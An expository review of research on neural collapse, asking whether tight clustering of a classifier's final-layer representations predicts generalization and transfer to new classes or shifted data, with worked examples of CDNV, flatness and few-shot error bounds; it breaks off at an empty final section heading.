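# Does clustering of final-layer representations predict out-of-distribution transfer?

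## What clustering and transfer mean here

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. After training, the numbers it computes in its last hidden layer tend to form clusters, with examples of the same class close together and different classes well apart. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described an extreme form of this pattern and named it neural collapse. They proposed that it helps explain why networks do well on examples that were not in their training data.

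If tight clusters make a network generalize, then anyone with the network and its training data could measure the clusters and predict how well the network will do on out-of-distribution data before collecting any. Out-of-distribution data comes from a different source than the training data or contains different classes. Experiments since 2020 have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers have used "clusters", "transfer" and "predict" to mean several things.

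### The final layer

A deep classifier is a stack of layers with a linear classifier on top. The layers below the linear classifier turn an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers h(x), called the final-layer representation. Many papers call it the "penultimate-layer feature" because they count the linear classifier as the last layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The linear classifier has a weight vector w and a bias b for each class, computes the score w·h(x) + b for each, and outputs the class with the highest score.

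A classifier of this kind can separate classes only with flat boundaries. The points where two classes have equal scores form a plane, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. If the points for cats form a ring around the points for dogs, no choice of weights will separate them, and the layers below have to rearrange the points first. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attribute this to pressure from the training loss, which acts directly on the last layer and produces any linear separability in earlier layers as a by-product.

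Separability is a weaker property than clustering. Two long parallel streaks of points are perfectly separable, but neither is a tight cluster. Separable classes become tight clusters because of the shape of the loss.

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. With two classes, an example whose right class leads by a score margin m contributes log(1 + e^(−m)). This loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep reducing it even after the network classifies every training example correctly. For a given average margin, the average loss is lowest when the margins are equal. Two examples with margins of 1 and 5 have an average loss of 0.160, compared with 0.049 when both margins are 3. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), gives the general result that replacing all the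 outputs of a class with their average cannot increase the cross-entropy.

That argument covers only the spread that changes the scores. Spread in directions to which the classifier gives no weight doesn't affect the loss, so removing it takes a penalty on size. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) studies a simplified model that treats the final-layer representations as free variables, as if the lower layers could produce any points. In that model, at every global minimum of cross-entropy with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), each class has shrunk to a point and the points are arranged symmetrically. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that the best solutions for two real architectures are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation tightens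 with depth. Neither result shows that a given training run will reach the minimum.

### Neural collapse as first reported

Papyan, Han and Donoho came to the pattern by measurement. They trained three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST up to ImageNet, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They call this stretch the terminal phase of training. It begins at the epoch, or pass through the training data, at which training error first reaches zero. In practice they set the mark at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, since some of the labels in these datasets are wrong. The loss is still above zero at that point and goes on falling, and as it falls four things happen:

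- NC1, variability collapse: the representations of the training examples converge on the mean of their class.
- NC2, symmetric spacing: the class means, measured from the mean of all classes, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as equal angles allow. The geometric name is a simplex equiangular tight frame. Two classes point in opposite directions, three sit 120 degrees apart, and ten sit about 96 degrees apart.
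- NC3, self-duality: the classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means, apart from a difference in scale.
- NC4, nearest centre: the classifier's output comes to match a simpler rule, which is to pick the class whose mean lies closest.

NC1 is the part that concerns clustering in the ordinary sense, with NC2 adding the spacing between clusters.

Papyan and colleagues credited this geometry with better generalization, robustness and interpretability. For generalization, they compared test accuracy when training error reached zero with test accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset and fell in three, with a median gain of about 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three drops were on ImageNet, where the DenseNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. For robustness, they computed the smallest change to a test image that would flip the network's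 prediction, relative to the size of the image, on 100 images per combination. The change required grew over the terminal phase by 0.25 on average but only 0.025 at the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the average. In their conclusion, they hypothesize that the benefits of training so far past zero error are "directly related to Neural Collapse".

This is weak evidence for a causal claim. Collapse and accuracy both changed during training, but so did much else about the networks, and the experiments never varied collapse while holding the rest of training fixed. The test images also came from the same datasets as the training images, so the accuracy figures don't measure performance under a change of distribution.

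A year later, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) extended the idea to transfer, arguing in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse carries over to classes the network never trained on. In November 2026, *Topological Neural Collapse* still gave collapse's link to generalization and to transfer to new classes as the reason it matters.

The pattern is less universal than it looked in 2020. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) find that it does not emerge under AdamW, a common rule for updating a network's weights, because of how AdamW applies weight decay. Their proof is for a simplified relative of AdamW and concerns the arrangement of class means and classifier weights (NC2 and NC3). It does not establish how tightly each class's representations cluster.

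### Measuring the clusters

Write μ₁ for the mean of the representations of class 1. The within-class variance of that class is the average squared distance of its examples from the mean:

Var₁ = average of ‖h(x) − μ₁‖² over the examples x of class 1

The between-class distance is the distance between two such means, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖. Neither quantity means much alone. If one doubles every representation and halves the classifier's weights, the scores stay exactly as they were, yet the variance is four times as large and the distance twice as large. Dividing the variance by the squared distance cancels the scale. Galanti and colleagues do this in the class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV:

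CDNV = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2 ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

With more than two classes, one averages over all pairs. A lower value means tighter clusters.

If two classes each have a variance of 4, a typical example lies about 2 units from its class's centre. The CDNV is (4 + 4) / (2 × 100) = 0.04 when the centres are 10 units apart, and (4 + 4) / (2 × 16) = 0.25 when they are 4 units apart.

A nearest-centre classifier puts its boundary halfway between the centres, which is 5 units from each centre at the wider spacing and 2 units at the narrower. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, at most 4/25, or 16%, of examples can lie 5 or more units from their centre along the line between the centres. For 2 units the limit is 4/4, or 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Actual error rates can be far lower than these limits. If all the variance lay along that line and the examples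 followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of them would cross the boundary at the wider spacing and about 16% at the narrower.

If none of the variance lay along the line, no example would cross at either spacing, and the CDNV would still be 0.04 and 0.25. It counts spread in every direction, although only spread along the line between two centres can carry an example over the boundary. For this reason Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, work with a directional CDNV that counts only the variance along that line. (They also write the ordinary CDNV without the 2 in the denominator, so the same two examples would come out at 0.08 and 0.5.)

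The NC1 metric treats all the classes at once. It needs two covariance matrices, which record the amount of spread in each direction: Σ_W for the spread of training examples around their class means, and Σ_B for the spread of the class means around the global mean. For C classes, the form that Papyan and colleagues used is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. The result works as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the spread between classes and the noise is the spread within them.

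Several later papers, including one by Súkeník and colleagues, use the simpler ratio Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B). In the example with centres 10 units apart, each centre lies 5 units from the global mean, so the simpler ratio is 4/25 = 0.16 regardless of the spread's direction. The original version gives 0.08 if all the spread lies along the line between the centres and 0 if none of it does. Two papers can therefore correctly report different values of "NC1" for the same network.

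The field also has no agreed value below which a network counts as collapsed. In theory the metrics go to zero, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the metrics level off at small positive values in real training runs. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, sets the threshold at 0.01 for some networks and 0.05 for others, depending on depth and activation function. It is safer to describe collapse as a matter of degree than to classify networks as collapsed or not.

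### What "predicts" can hide

The claim that tighter clusters predict better transfer is incomplete until one knows which data the clusters were measured on. The data could be the training examples, held-out examples from the same distribution, shifted versions of the inputs, or examples from the target classes. These can give quite different results, since a network can map its training examples almost to points and still spread out new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, define collapse on the training set and collapse on the test distribution as separate properties, having found that it is often unclear which one a paper is about.

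The choice of data also determines whether CDNV can forecast transfer. Anyone with the training set can compute its CDNV before any target data exist. Computing CDNV on the target data requires target labels to locate the class centres, unless one trusts the network's own guesses, and anyone with those labels could simply measure accuracy. When the target CDNV is low enough, the Chebyshev argument nearly guarantees that a nearest-centre classifier will do well on the target data. A correlation between target CDNV and accuracy may help explain good transfer, but it is of little use for predicting transfer in advance.

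"Transfer" covers at least four procedures, which differ in whether the classes change and in how much of the network someone retrains.

| Kind of transfer | Classes in the new data | What the user retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Same-class shift | The same as in training | Nothing |
| Few-shot learning | New | A simple classifier on frozen representations, from a handful of labelled examples per class |
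| Linear probe | New or the same | A linear classifier on frozen representations, often from many examples |
| Full fine-tuning | New or the same | Every parameter of the network |

In a same-class shift, the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same. For example, the photographs may be noisy, or the objects may appear against unfamiliar backgrounds. The network keeps its original classifier. New classes require a new classifier, because the original has no outputs for them.

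The linear probe began as a way to measure how linearly separable the classes are at a given layer. Alain and Bengio fit a linear classifier to the layer's frozen representations and used its error as the measure. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network, so it can be done at any layer and at any point in training. The probe can also use labels the network wasn't trained on. For example, a probe on a network trained to classify animals could test whether its representations still encode the background of the picture.

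A representation can do well on probe accuracy and poorly on tightness, or the reverse. The parallel streaks described earlier would give a perfect probe but, if they were long enough, a very poor CDNV. Perfect collapse would put every dog at a single point, so a probe could still tell dogs from cats but could not distinguish breeds.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, define full fine-tuning as gradient descent on all the parameters, starting from the pretrained ones, whereas linear probing changes only the classifier on top. Clustering measured before full fine-tuning therefore describes a geometry that the fine-tuning then alters. The paper also uses "in-distribution" for new samples from the same distribution as the data for the probe or the fine-tuning, which may differ from the pretraining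 data. A test set can therefore be in-distribution in this sense but out-of-distribution relative to the pretraining data.

Papers on collapse often mention out-of-distribution detection alongside transfer, but detection is a separate task, which involves flagging unfamiliar inputs without having to classify them.

The sign of the correlation between clustering and transfer can depend on whether researchers compare different networks, different layers of one network, different moments in a training run, or different test sets for a single network. Suppose network A's CDNV falls from 0.50 to 0.20 during training while its accuracy on a new dataset rises from 40% to 60%, and network B's CDNV falls from 0.30 to 0.05 while its accuracy rises from 30% to 50%. Within each run, tighter clusters go with better transfer. But someone choosing between the finished networks needs to compare them with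 each other, and there B has tighter clusters and transfers worse.

Because the classifier sits on the last layer only, clusters tend to get tighter with depth, so a difference in transfer between two layers could come from either depth or tightness. Ranking several test sets for one network requires a measurement on the shifted data, because a measurement on the training data is the same for every test set.

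A correlation found in one of these settings may not hold in another. For example, if the CDNV of the training classes falls during training while few-shot accuracy rises, that is weak evidence about which of two trained networks will do better on photographs taken in fog.

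## Does clustering explain performance on the training distribution?

If tight clusters make a network generalize, the effect should be easiest to find on new examples from the training distribution, where neither the kind of input nor the classes have changed. Researchers have looked for it there in a contest on predicting test accuracy, in experiments with random labels, and in networks that start to generalize long after they have memorized their training data. This work tests networks on data from the same source as the training data, so it provides only indirect evidence about out-of-distribution transfer. If clustering failed to predict accuracy on the training distribution, it could still predict accuracy under a shift, but the usual reason for expecting it to do so would be gone.

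### The 2020 contest

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest on predicting generalization, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each entry was a program that took a trained network and its training set, without access to test data, and returned one number. The number had to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The organizers had trained all the networks to nearly the same, near-zero training loss, so ranking them by gap is essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out. Test accuracy could differ by as much as 20 percentage points between two networks with the same architecture and regularization.

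The contest had eight tasks, each a set of image classifiers trained on one dataset with different settings, such as depth, batch size and weight decay. Only the last four tasks counted in choosing the winner.

The scoring had to account for confounders such as depth. If deeper networks in some family generalize better, an entrant's number that only tracks depth would rank them well but add nothing to what anyone could read off the architecture. The organizers therefore took pairs of networks and computed how much the entrant's ordering of a pair reveals about the true ordering once some of the networks' settings are known. They repeated this for different sets of known settings and kept the lowest result. This quantity, a normalized conditional mutual information, runs from 0 to 1. The published scores are 100 times larger, as a worked example in the forum thread *explain the baseline behavior*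 shows.

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry. They reasoned that a network which gives similar representations to objects of the same class has probably picked up on what defines the class. To measure this they used the Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure of cluster quality. Write μᵢ for the mean representation of class i at some layer, and Sᵢ for its scatter, which in the usual version is the square root of the within-class variance. For C classes,

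DB = (1/C) Σᵢ max over j ≠ i of (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

For each class, the formula finds the other class that overlaps with it most and records the ratio of their combined scatter to the distance between their centres. It then averages these ratios over the classes. A lower value means tighter clusters. Two classes with a variance of 4 each have an index of (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4 when their centres are 10 units apart and 1.0 when they are 4 units apart. When the variances are equal, as here, the index for a pair is twice the square root of its CDNV, so the two measures put such pairs in the same order. (Natekar and Sharma got better results on most tasks by averaging over the other classes instead of taking the maximum.)

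The entry multiplied this index by a second quantity that does not directly measure clustering. To compute it, Natekar and Sharma averaged pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network misclassified the blends. They call this label-wise mixup. They also submitted a margin-based measure, which estimates how far blended examples lie from the network's decision boundaries.

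| Task | Data and type of network | Clustering × mixup | Margin on blended examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 (practice) | SVHN, network-in-network | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| 4 (development) | CINIC-10, convolutional with batch normalization | 31.79 | 43.22 |
| 5 (development) | CINIC-10, the same without batch normalization | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| 6 (final) | Oxford Flowers, network-in-network | 43.99 | 11.46 |
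| 7 (final) | Oxford Pets, network-in-network | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| 8 (final) | Fashion-MNIST, VGG-like | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| 9 (final) | CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 25.86 | 20.78 |

The product of clustering and mixup averaged 22.9 on the four final tasks, against 13.9 for the margin measure. Most of that lead came from the flowers task. The margin measure scored higher on all four earlier tasks. On CIFAR-10, the product scored zero for one type of network and 25.86 for another.

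It's hard to say how much of this is due to clustering. On the two practice tasks, the index alone scored 1.76 and 7.98, and mixup alone scored 0.00 and 22.75. Natekar and Sharma had only limited access to the final tasks and give no separate scores for them.

The index, the best-known successful clustering measure, also didn't measure the final layer. The general-purpose version, which appears to be the one in the winning product, used the first layer of each network because Natekar and Sharma found this best for comparing different architectures. When they tuned the index to the two practice tasks and moved it to the third-from-last layer, its scores rose to 25.22 and 22.19. They advised against the penultimate layer because its representations may have converged to something consistent "irrespective of generalization gap", so they suspected that final-layer clustering would be uninformative.

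The contest was also narrow in that all the networks were image classifiers without skip connections, and the organizers mentioned transfer learning only as a possible track for a later edition. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) later described a method that does not use the geometry of representations. It trains an image generator on the training set and tests each network on the synthetic images. On the benchmark's tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks, this method beat all of the top three teams by a large margin.

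### Collapse when there is nothing to learn

A large network can memorize randomly assigned labels, but they contain no pattern that could carry over to new examples. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) cites experiments by Mixon and co-authors (2020) in which neural collapse emerged even with random labels. This is expected, because the loss rewards equal margins within a class whether or not the class means anything. Collapse of the training examples in the last layer therefore isn't sufficient for generalization.

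They propose looking at the layers below the last and classifying the training examples at each layer by the nearest class mean. They define a network's effective depth as the lowest layer at which this rule gets all but a small fraction ε of the training examples right. A network that separates the classes early has a small effective depth, and the layers above it are in a sense redundant.

They then trained ten-layer convolutional networks on data with a growing share of random labels. On MNIST, the last layer separated the classes perfectly with up to 10% of the labels corrupted, so separation at that layer did not reveal the corruption. The effective depth, however, rose from 5 with clean labels to 10 with 2% corrupted (ε = 0.01). On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 5 with clean labels to 6 with 10% or 25% corrupted (ε = 0.02).

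They use this to bound test error. Suppose a trained network has a smaller effective depth than any network of its kind would need to fit the same data plus a second batch in which a fraction p of the labels is random. Then it probably misclassifies at most about a fraction p of the second batch, since otherwise it would itself be a shallow network that fits the data and that many bad labels. The argument assumes that the network's mistakes are spread evenly over examples and classes, which they admit may not hold in practice.

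The resulting bounds on test error were loose but informative. The bound was 10% on MNIST, where the actual error was 0.75%, and 20% on Fashion-MNIST, where it was 10%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 66% and the actual error was about 27%. For the same networks, older bounds based on the size of the weights were in the thousands or far higher, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

This is better evidence that clustering can detect memorized noise than that it can rank good networks, because the experiments varied the labels and not the quality of networks trained on clean data. The result does agree with Natekar and Sharma's observation that the layers before the last are more informative.

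### Grokking and the order of events

Networks trained on random labels can form clusters without generalizing, so clustering is not sufficient for generalization. Whether it is necessary is hard to tell from ordinary training, because clusters tighten and test accuracy improves over much the same period.

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova et al., 2025) uses grokking, which Power et al. described in 2022, to separate fitting the training data from generalization. A network that groks first memorizes its training set while its accuracy on held-out examples stays near chance. Held-out accuracy then climbs steeply, often tens or hundreds of thousands of steps later. Properties tied to fitting the training data should therefore appear early in the run, and those tied to generalization should appear late.

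The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 97-hour clock, 50 + 60 is 13. The network receives two numbers and must choose the answer from 97 classes. The full addition table has only 9,409 entries, so researchers can check every held-out input, an advantage that *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) also notes.

Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on tasks of this kind for 10⁶ steps, using half of the table for training and half for validation, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They used AdamW with a high weight decay of 1.0. Throughout training they tracked clustering in the penultimate layer, using a version of CDNV that sums over pairs of classes instead of averaging, and flatness, which is how little the training loss changes when the weights change slightly.

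The measures of clustering and flatness both fell sharply when the network began to generalize. But clustering had already begun to tighten during memorization, while flatness had not changed. Han and colleagues conclude that flatness is the better sign that generalization has begun.

The timing alone is weak evidence that clustering is unnecessary for generalization, because a necessary condition can be met early. In these runs the network also fitted its training data long before it generalized, which doesn't mean that fitting the data was unnecessary. The early tightening does show that the degree of clustering reached during memorization was not enough for generalization.

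There is also some doubt about which geometry to look for in this task. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 and found that the classifier's weight vectors lay on a circle in two dimensions. They followed the cyclic order of the numbers, up to a relabelling, with neighbours less than 4 degrees apart. The symmetric arrangement of neural collapse would instead need 96 dimensions for the 97 classes, with every pair of classes about 91 degrees apart.

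Tan and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between cross-entropy and the size of the weight matrix. In their example, spreading 97 classes through 96 dimensions instead of placing them on a circle lowers the cross-entropy by only about 0.24, but raises a standard measure of the matrix's size from 13.9 to 96.5. A penalty coefficient of about 0.003 on that measure is enough to give the circle the lower total loss.

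The result concerns the spacing of classes (NC2), so the representations can still cluster tightly around each point of the circle. But the spacing affects ratios such as CDNV. For the same within-class variance and distance from the origin, two neighbouring classes on the circle have a CDNV about 480 times as high as two classes in the symmetric arrangement. A network can therefore have the right structure for the task and still look poorly clustered when measured by CDNV.

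### Suppressing the clusters

Han and colleagues tested more directly whether accuracy depends on clustering by trying to prevent clustering in ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They subtracted a multiple of the clustering measure from the training loss, so the network could lower its loss by spreading each class out or moving the class centres together. With a multiplier of 0.001, the measure dropped briefly at first, then rose for the rest of the 250 epochs. The angles between class means also moved far from the symmetric arrangement. Across three seeds, training and validation accuracy were the same as in ordinary training, with validation accuracy around 78%.

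Unlike the timing, this result bears on whether clustering is necessary for accuracy, because the intervention suppressed clustering without lowering accuracy. The paper's abstract says that networks encouraged to collapse generalized equally well too, but Han and colleagues document in detail only the experiments that suppress collapse.

The intervention worked only under limited conditions. A multiplier ten times larger made training unstable and kept validation accuracy below 60%, while smaller multipliers had little or no effect. When Han and colleagues added standard data augmentation (random crops and flips) and adapted the network to small images, validation accuracy reached 94%, but the 0.001 penalty no longer loosened the clusters. They therefore showed that a mediocre CIFAR-10 classifier does not need tight clusters, but whether a good one does is still an open question.

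CDNV measures spread in all directions, so a network under this penalty could easily raise it by scattering examples in directions that the classifier ignores. Han and colleagues used CDNV throughout, so their result counts against the claim that classes must be compact overall. It doesn't show that a network can generalize when examples are widely spread in the directions that affect its decisions, which would be surprising.

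### Relative flatness

Han and colleagues propose that generalization really depends on flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. The standard measure is curvature, but it has the same scale problem as raw variance, since rescaling the layers can change it without changing any output. Relative flatness, which Petzka and co-authors introduced in 2021, corrects for this by scaling the curvature by the size of the weights. Despite the name, a low relative flatness means a flat solution.

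For the last layer of a classifier with cross-entropy loss, Han and colleagues compute the measure for a single example as

‖W‖² · ‖h(x)‖² · (1 − Σ p²)

where W is the matrix of classifier weights and the sum runs over the probabilities p that the network assigns to the classes. The last factor measures uncertainty. It is zero when one class gets all the probability and, with ten classes, 0.9 when all of them get the same.

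If all four properties of neural collapse hold exactly, the classifier's weights equal the centred class means multiplied by a scale factor λ. Every example then has the same score margin, which is proportional to λ. As training continues, the network can keep lowering its loss by increasing λ. The squared weights grow with λ², but the uncertainty shrinks exponentially in λ, so their product goes to zero. With ten classes and class means at distance 1 from the global mean, the theorem's upper bound falls from about 1.5 at λ = 10 to about 0.00009 at λ = 20.

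Collapse therefore leads to flatness if training goes on long enough. Han and colleagues state that collapse alone guarantees nothing, since the clusters can be perfect while λ is still small, and that networks can become flat without collapsing, as they did in the suppression runs. On their account, collapse often accompanies generalization because it is one of several routes to flatness.

To test whether flatness is necessary, they reversed the sign of the usual goal and rewarded networks for sharp solutions. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but validation accuracy fell:

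| Network | Dataset | Validation accuracy, ordinary training | Validation accuracy, flatness penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (images) | about 78% | about 60% |
| Small vision transformer | ImageNet-100 (images) | about 43% | about 38% |
| TinyBERT | SST-5 (sentiment of film reviews) | about 44% | about 38% |
| DistilGPT2 | SST-5 | about 45% | about 37% |

When they removed the penalty partway through training, validation accuracy recovered to about the ordinary level. On CIFAR-10, the flatness measure fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. The jump in accuracy resembles grokking, though grokking doesn't normally occur in these settings. But they also raised the learning rate and added weight decay at the same time, so the recovery can't be attributed to removing the penalty alone.

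Calling flatness "necessary" overstates these results. With a weaker penalty on CIFAR-10, the flatness measure stayed high, which indicates a sharp solution, but validation accuracy ended only slightly below 78%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a network can reach sharp solutions this way without losing much accuracy, and their discussion more cautiously calls flatness "potentially necessary".

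Flatness is also not sufficient for generalization. The theorem doesn't assume that the labels are meaningful, so a network that collapses fully on random labels will also end up flat if training continues. Han and colleagues therefore also require the training representations to be representative of the whole data distribution. In their grokking runs, an estimate of representativeness improved just as validation accuracy first rose. Representativeness may explain much of the generalization, and checking it requires some knowledge of data outside the training set.

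### Explaining grokking by collapse

Sakamoto and Sato (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*. They attribute the late rise in accuracy to shrinking within-class variance, measured over the whole distribution rather than just the training examples.

Their argument has three steps. The first is a bound on test error. Take a class whose mean lies on the correct side of the boundary with a rival class, at a distance m from it, and let V be the variance of the class over all possible examples. Then the share of examples that the network confuses with the rival is at most

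1 / (1 + m²/V)

With a variance of 4 and a boundary 5 units away, the limit is 4/29, or about 14%, and it falls towards zero as the variance shrinks. Next, they bound the difference between the variance over the whole distribution and the variance over the training examples, and this bound shrinks as the number of examples per class grows. Last, they show that the time that suffices to fit the training data does not depend on weight decay, while the time that suffices for the variance to collapse is proportional to 1 divided by the weight decay. The second time can therefore be far longer when weight decay is weak, and the delay between the two would be the delay seen in grokking.

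Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on MNIST, with initial weights eight times their usual size to induce grokking. As the theory suggests, the variance fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted its training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. These results are averages over five seeds. Sakamoto and Sato report similar results for convolutional networks and transformers.

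Sakamoto and Sato also answer Han and colleagues on timing. CDNV divides the variance by the distance between class centres, and the centres move apart as soon as the network fits its training data. The ratio can therefore fall during memorization even if the classes have not become more compact. This is a good point, and it means the early tightening in the modular-arithmetic runs may have been mostly the centres moving apart. Sakamoto and Sato instead divide the variance by the square of the largest representation length, which leaves out the distance between centres. They note that, unlike NC1, their measure goes to zero when all the representations merge into a single point. This is a defect, because no classifier could then tell the classes apart.

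The theory has gaps, though. The error bound shows that low variance guarantees few errors, but not that high variance implies many, so it can't show that collapse is necessary. The second step relies on the size of the weights in each layer. In the comparison by Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, the bounds that came out in the thousands or higher were built from similar quantities, so this step may well guarantee nothing for real networks. Hui and colleagues also found that collapse on the training set often fails to carry over to test data. The result on timing gives a point by which the variance must have shrunk, so it allows for a delay but doesn't prove that there will be one.

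Another complication is that Sakamoto and Sato varied weight decay. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) cites earlier work that attributes delayed generalization mainly to weight decay. If weight decay both compacts the classes and improves accuracy in some other way, compactness and accuracy would be correlated in these experiments even if neither caused the other.

The suppression runs don't settle the disagreement. Han and colleagues penalized low values of a ratio that a network can raise either by spreading out the examples within each class or by bringing the class centres closer together. The rescaled variance that Sakamoto and Sato care about could therefore have stayed low in those runs. A cleaner test would penalize low variance alone, hold weight decay and the distance between centres fixed, and check whether accuracy on new examples falls.

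## New classes learned from a few examples

The best evidence for the clustering hypothesis comes from few-shot learning, where the classes are new to the network. Researchers used to design special training methods for few-shot learning. In 2020, Tian et al. and Dhillon et al. separately found that an ordinary classifier trained on many classes produced representations competitive with those from the special methods.

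Clustering would explain this. If every new class forms a tight cluster, one example shows roughly where the cluster lies, and a classifier needs little other information. Galanti and colleagues used this idea to derive a limit on the error rate for new classes from the CDNV of the training examples, and tested their argument on four image datasets. If the argument holds, clustering in the training examples can help forecast performance on new classes, as the hypothesis implies.

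### From training examples to new classes

The l classes in the training set are the source classes, and the k new classes are the target classes. The network trains on m examples of each source class, and the user has n examples of each target class, where m is large and n is small.

The argument begins by showing that collapse on the training examples carries over to new examples of the same classes. The CDNV of the training examples relies on estimated centres and variances, which differ from the true ones by chance. If the estimate for two source classes is V, then with high probability the true CDNV is at most

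(V + B)(1 + A)²

Here A is the possible error in the two centres divided by the distance between them, and B is the possible error in the variances divided by the square of that distance. With V = 0.01, A = 0.1 and B = 0.02, the limit is about 0.036. Both errors shrink roughly as 1/√m, so using four times as many examples roughly halves them. This step assumes that the source centres stay well apart and that the network's weights are not too large for the number of examples. Hui and colleagues found that collapse often doesn't extend to test data, which suggests that these assumptions may not always hold.

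Galanti and colleagues treat each class as a single data point to generalize from source classes to target classes. A network that forms tight clusters for many randomly drawn classes will probably do so for a new class from the same pool, just as a network that does well on many randomly drawn examples will probably do well on a new example from the same source. The expected CDNV of two target classes is therefore at most the average CDNV of the source classes plus extra terms that shrink roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of source classes. Going from 5 source classes to 60 cuts these terms by a factor of about 3.5.

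This step requires the source and target classes to be drawn independently from the same distribution of classes. That is true by construction when researchers randomly assign 64 of 100 classes to the training set and 20 to the test set. It is much less plausible when a hospital uses a network trained on everyday photographs to classify X-rays.

The step also requires the centres of any two classes in the pool, including classes the network never saw, to be at least a distance Δ apart. The extra terms contain 1/Δ², so halving Δ makes them at least four times as large. Galanti and colleagues admit that there is no way to guarantee this separation. The result covers only the average over random pairs of target classes, so it may not hold for a particular pair, such as two similar breeds of dog.

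The last step turns the target CDNV into an error rate. The nearest-centre classifier now has to estimate each target centre from n examples. If V is the average CDNV of the target classes, the expected error is at most

16(k − 1) V (1 + 1/n)

This inequality assumes that the classes are equally common and that the n examples are drawn at random, but it holds regardless of what data the network was trained on.

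### What the bound guarantees

With two target classes and five examples of each, the limit on the error rate is 16 × 1 × 1.2 = 19.2 times the CDNV. A CDNV of 0.04 gives a limit of 0.77, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. A CDNV of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.19, which guarantees better performance than guessing.

The proof of this result uses quite loose bounds. A mistake can happen only if the example's distance from its own centre is at least a quarter of the distance between the two centres, or if the errors in the two estimated centres add up to at least half the distance between the centres. For a CDNV of 0.04, the first possibility contributes 0.64 to the bound on the error and the second contributes 0.13. If the centres were known exactly, a mistake would require the example's distance from its own centre to be at least half the distance between the centres, and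 Chebyshev's inequality would then limit the error to 0.16.

The bound is much better if the classes are spherically symmetric, meaning that the examples spread equally in every direction around their centre. In a representation with p dimensions, only a fraction 1/p of the variance then lies along the line between two centres, and the limit becomes

16(k − 1) V (1/p + 1/n)

The networks in the experiments had p = 256. With five examples per class, the two versions compare as follows:

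| Target classes | CDNV | Limit, any shape | Limit, spherical | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

If the classes are also Gaussian, the limit shrinks exponentially as p/V grows. For two classes with a CDNV of 0.01 and 256 dimensions, it is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The same CDNV can therefore go with a guarantee of 19% error or of practically none, depending on the shape of the clusters, which the CDNV does not measure. (The directional CDNV of Luthra and colleagues addresses this problem.)

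The two versions also differ in how much the limit falls with more examples. Going from one example per class to an unlimited number only halves the limit in the general version, but cuts it by a factor of 257 in the spherical version. Going from one example to five lowers the general limit by 40% and the spherical limit by 80%. On Mini-ImageNet, a standard few-shot dataset, the measured error fell by a third, from 41.9% to 28.0%. An upper limit need not fall at the same rate as the actual error, and these measurements used a different classifier, but the comparison provides no evidence that real classes are close to spherical.

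### Repairing the argument

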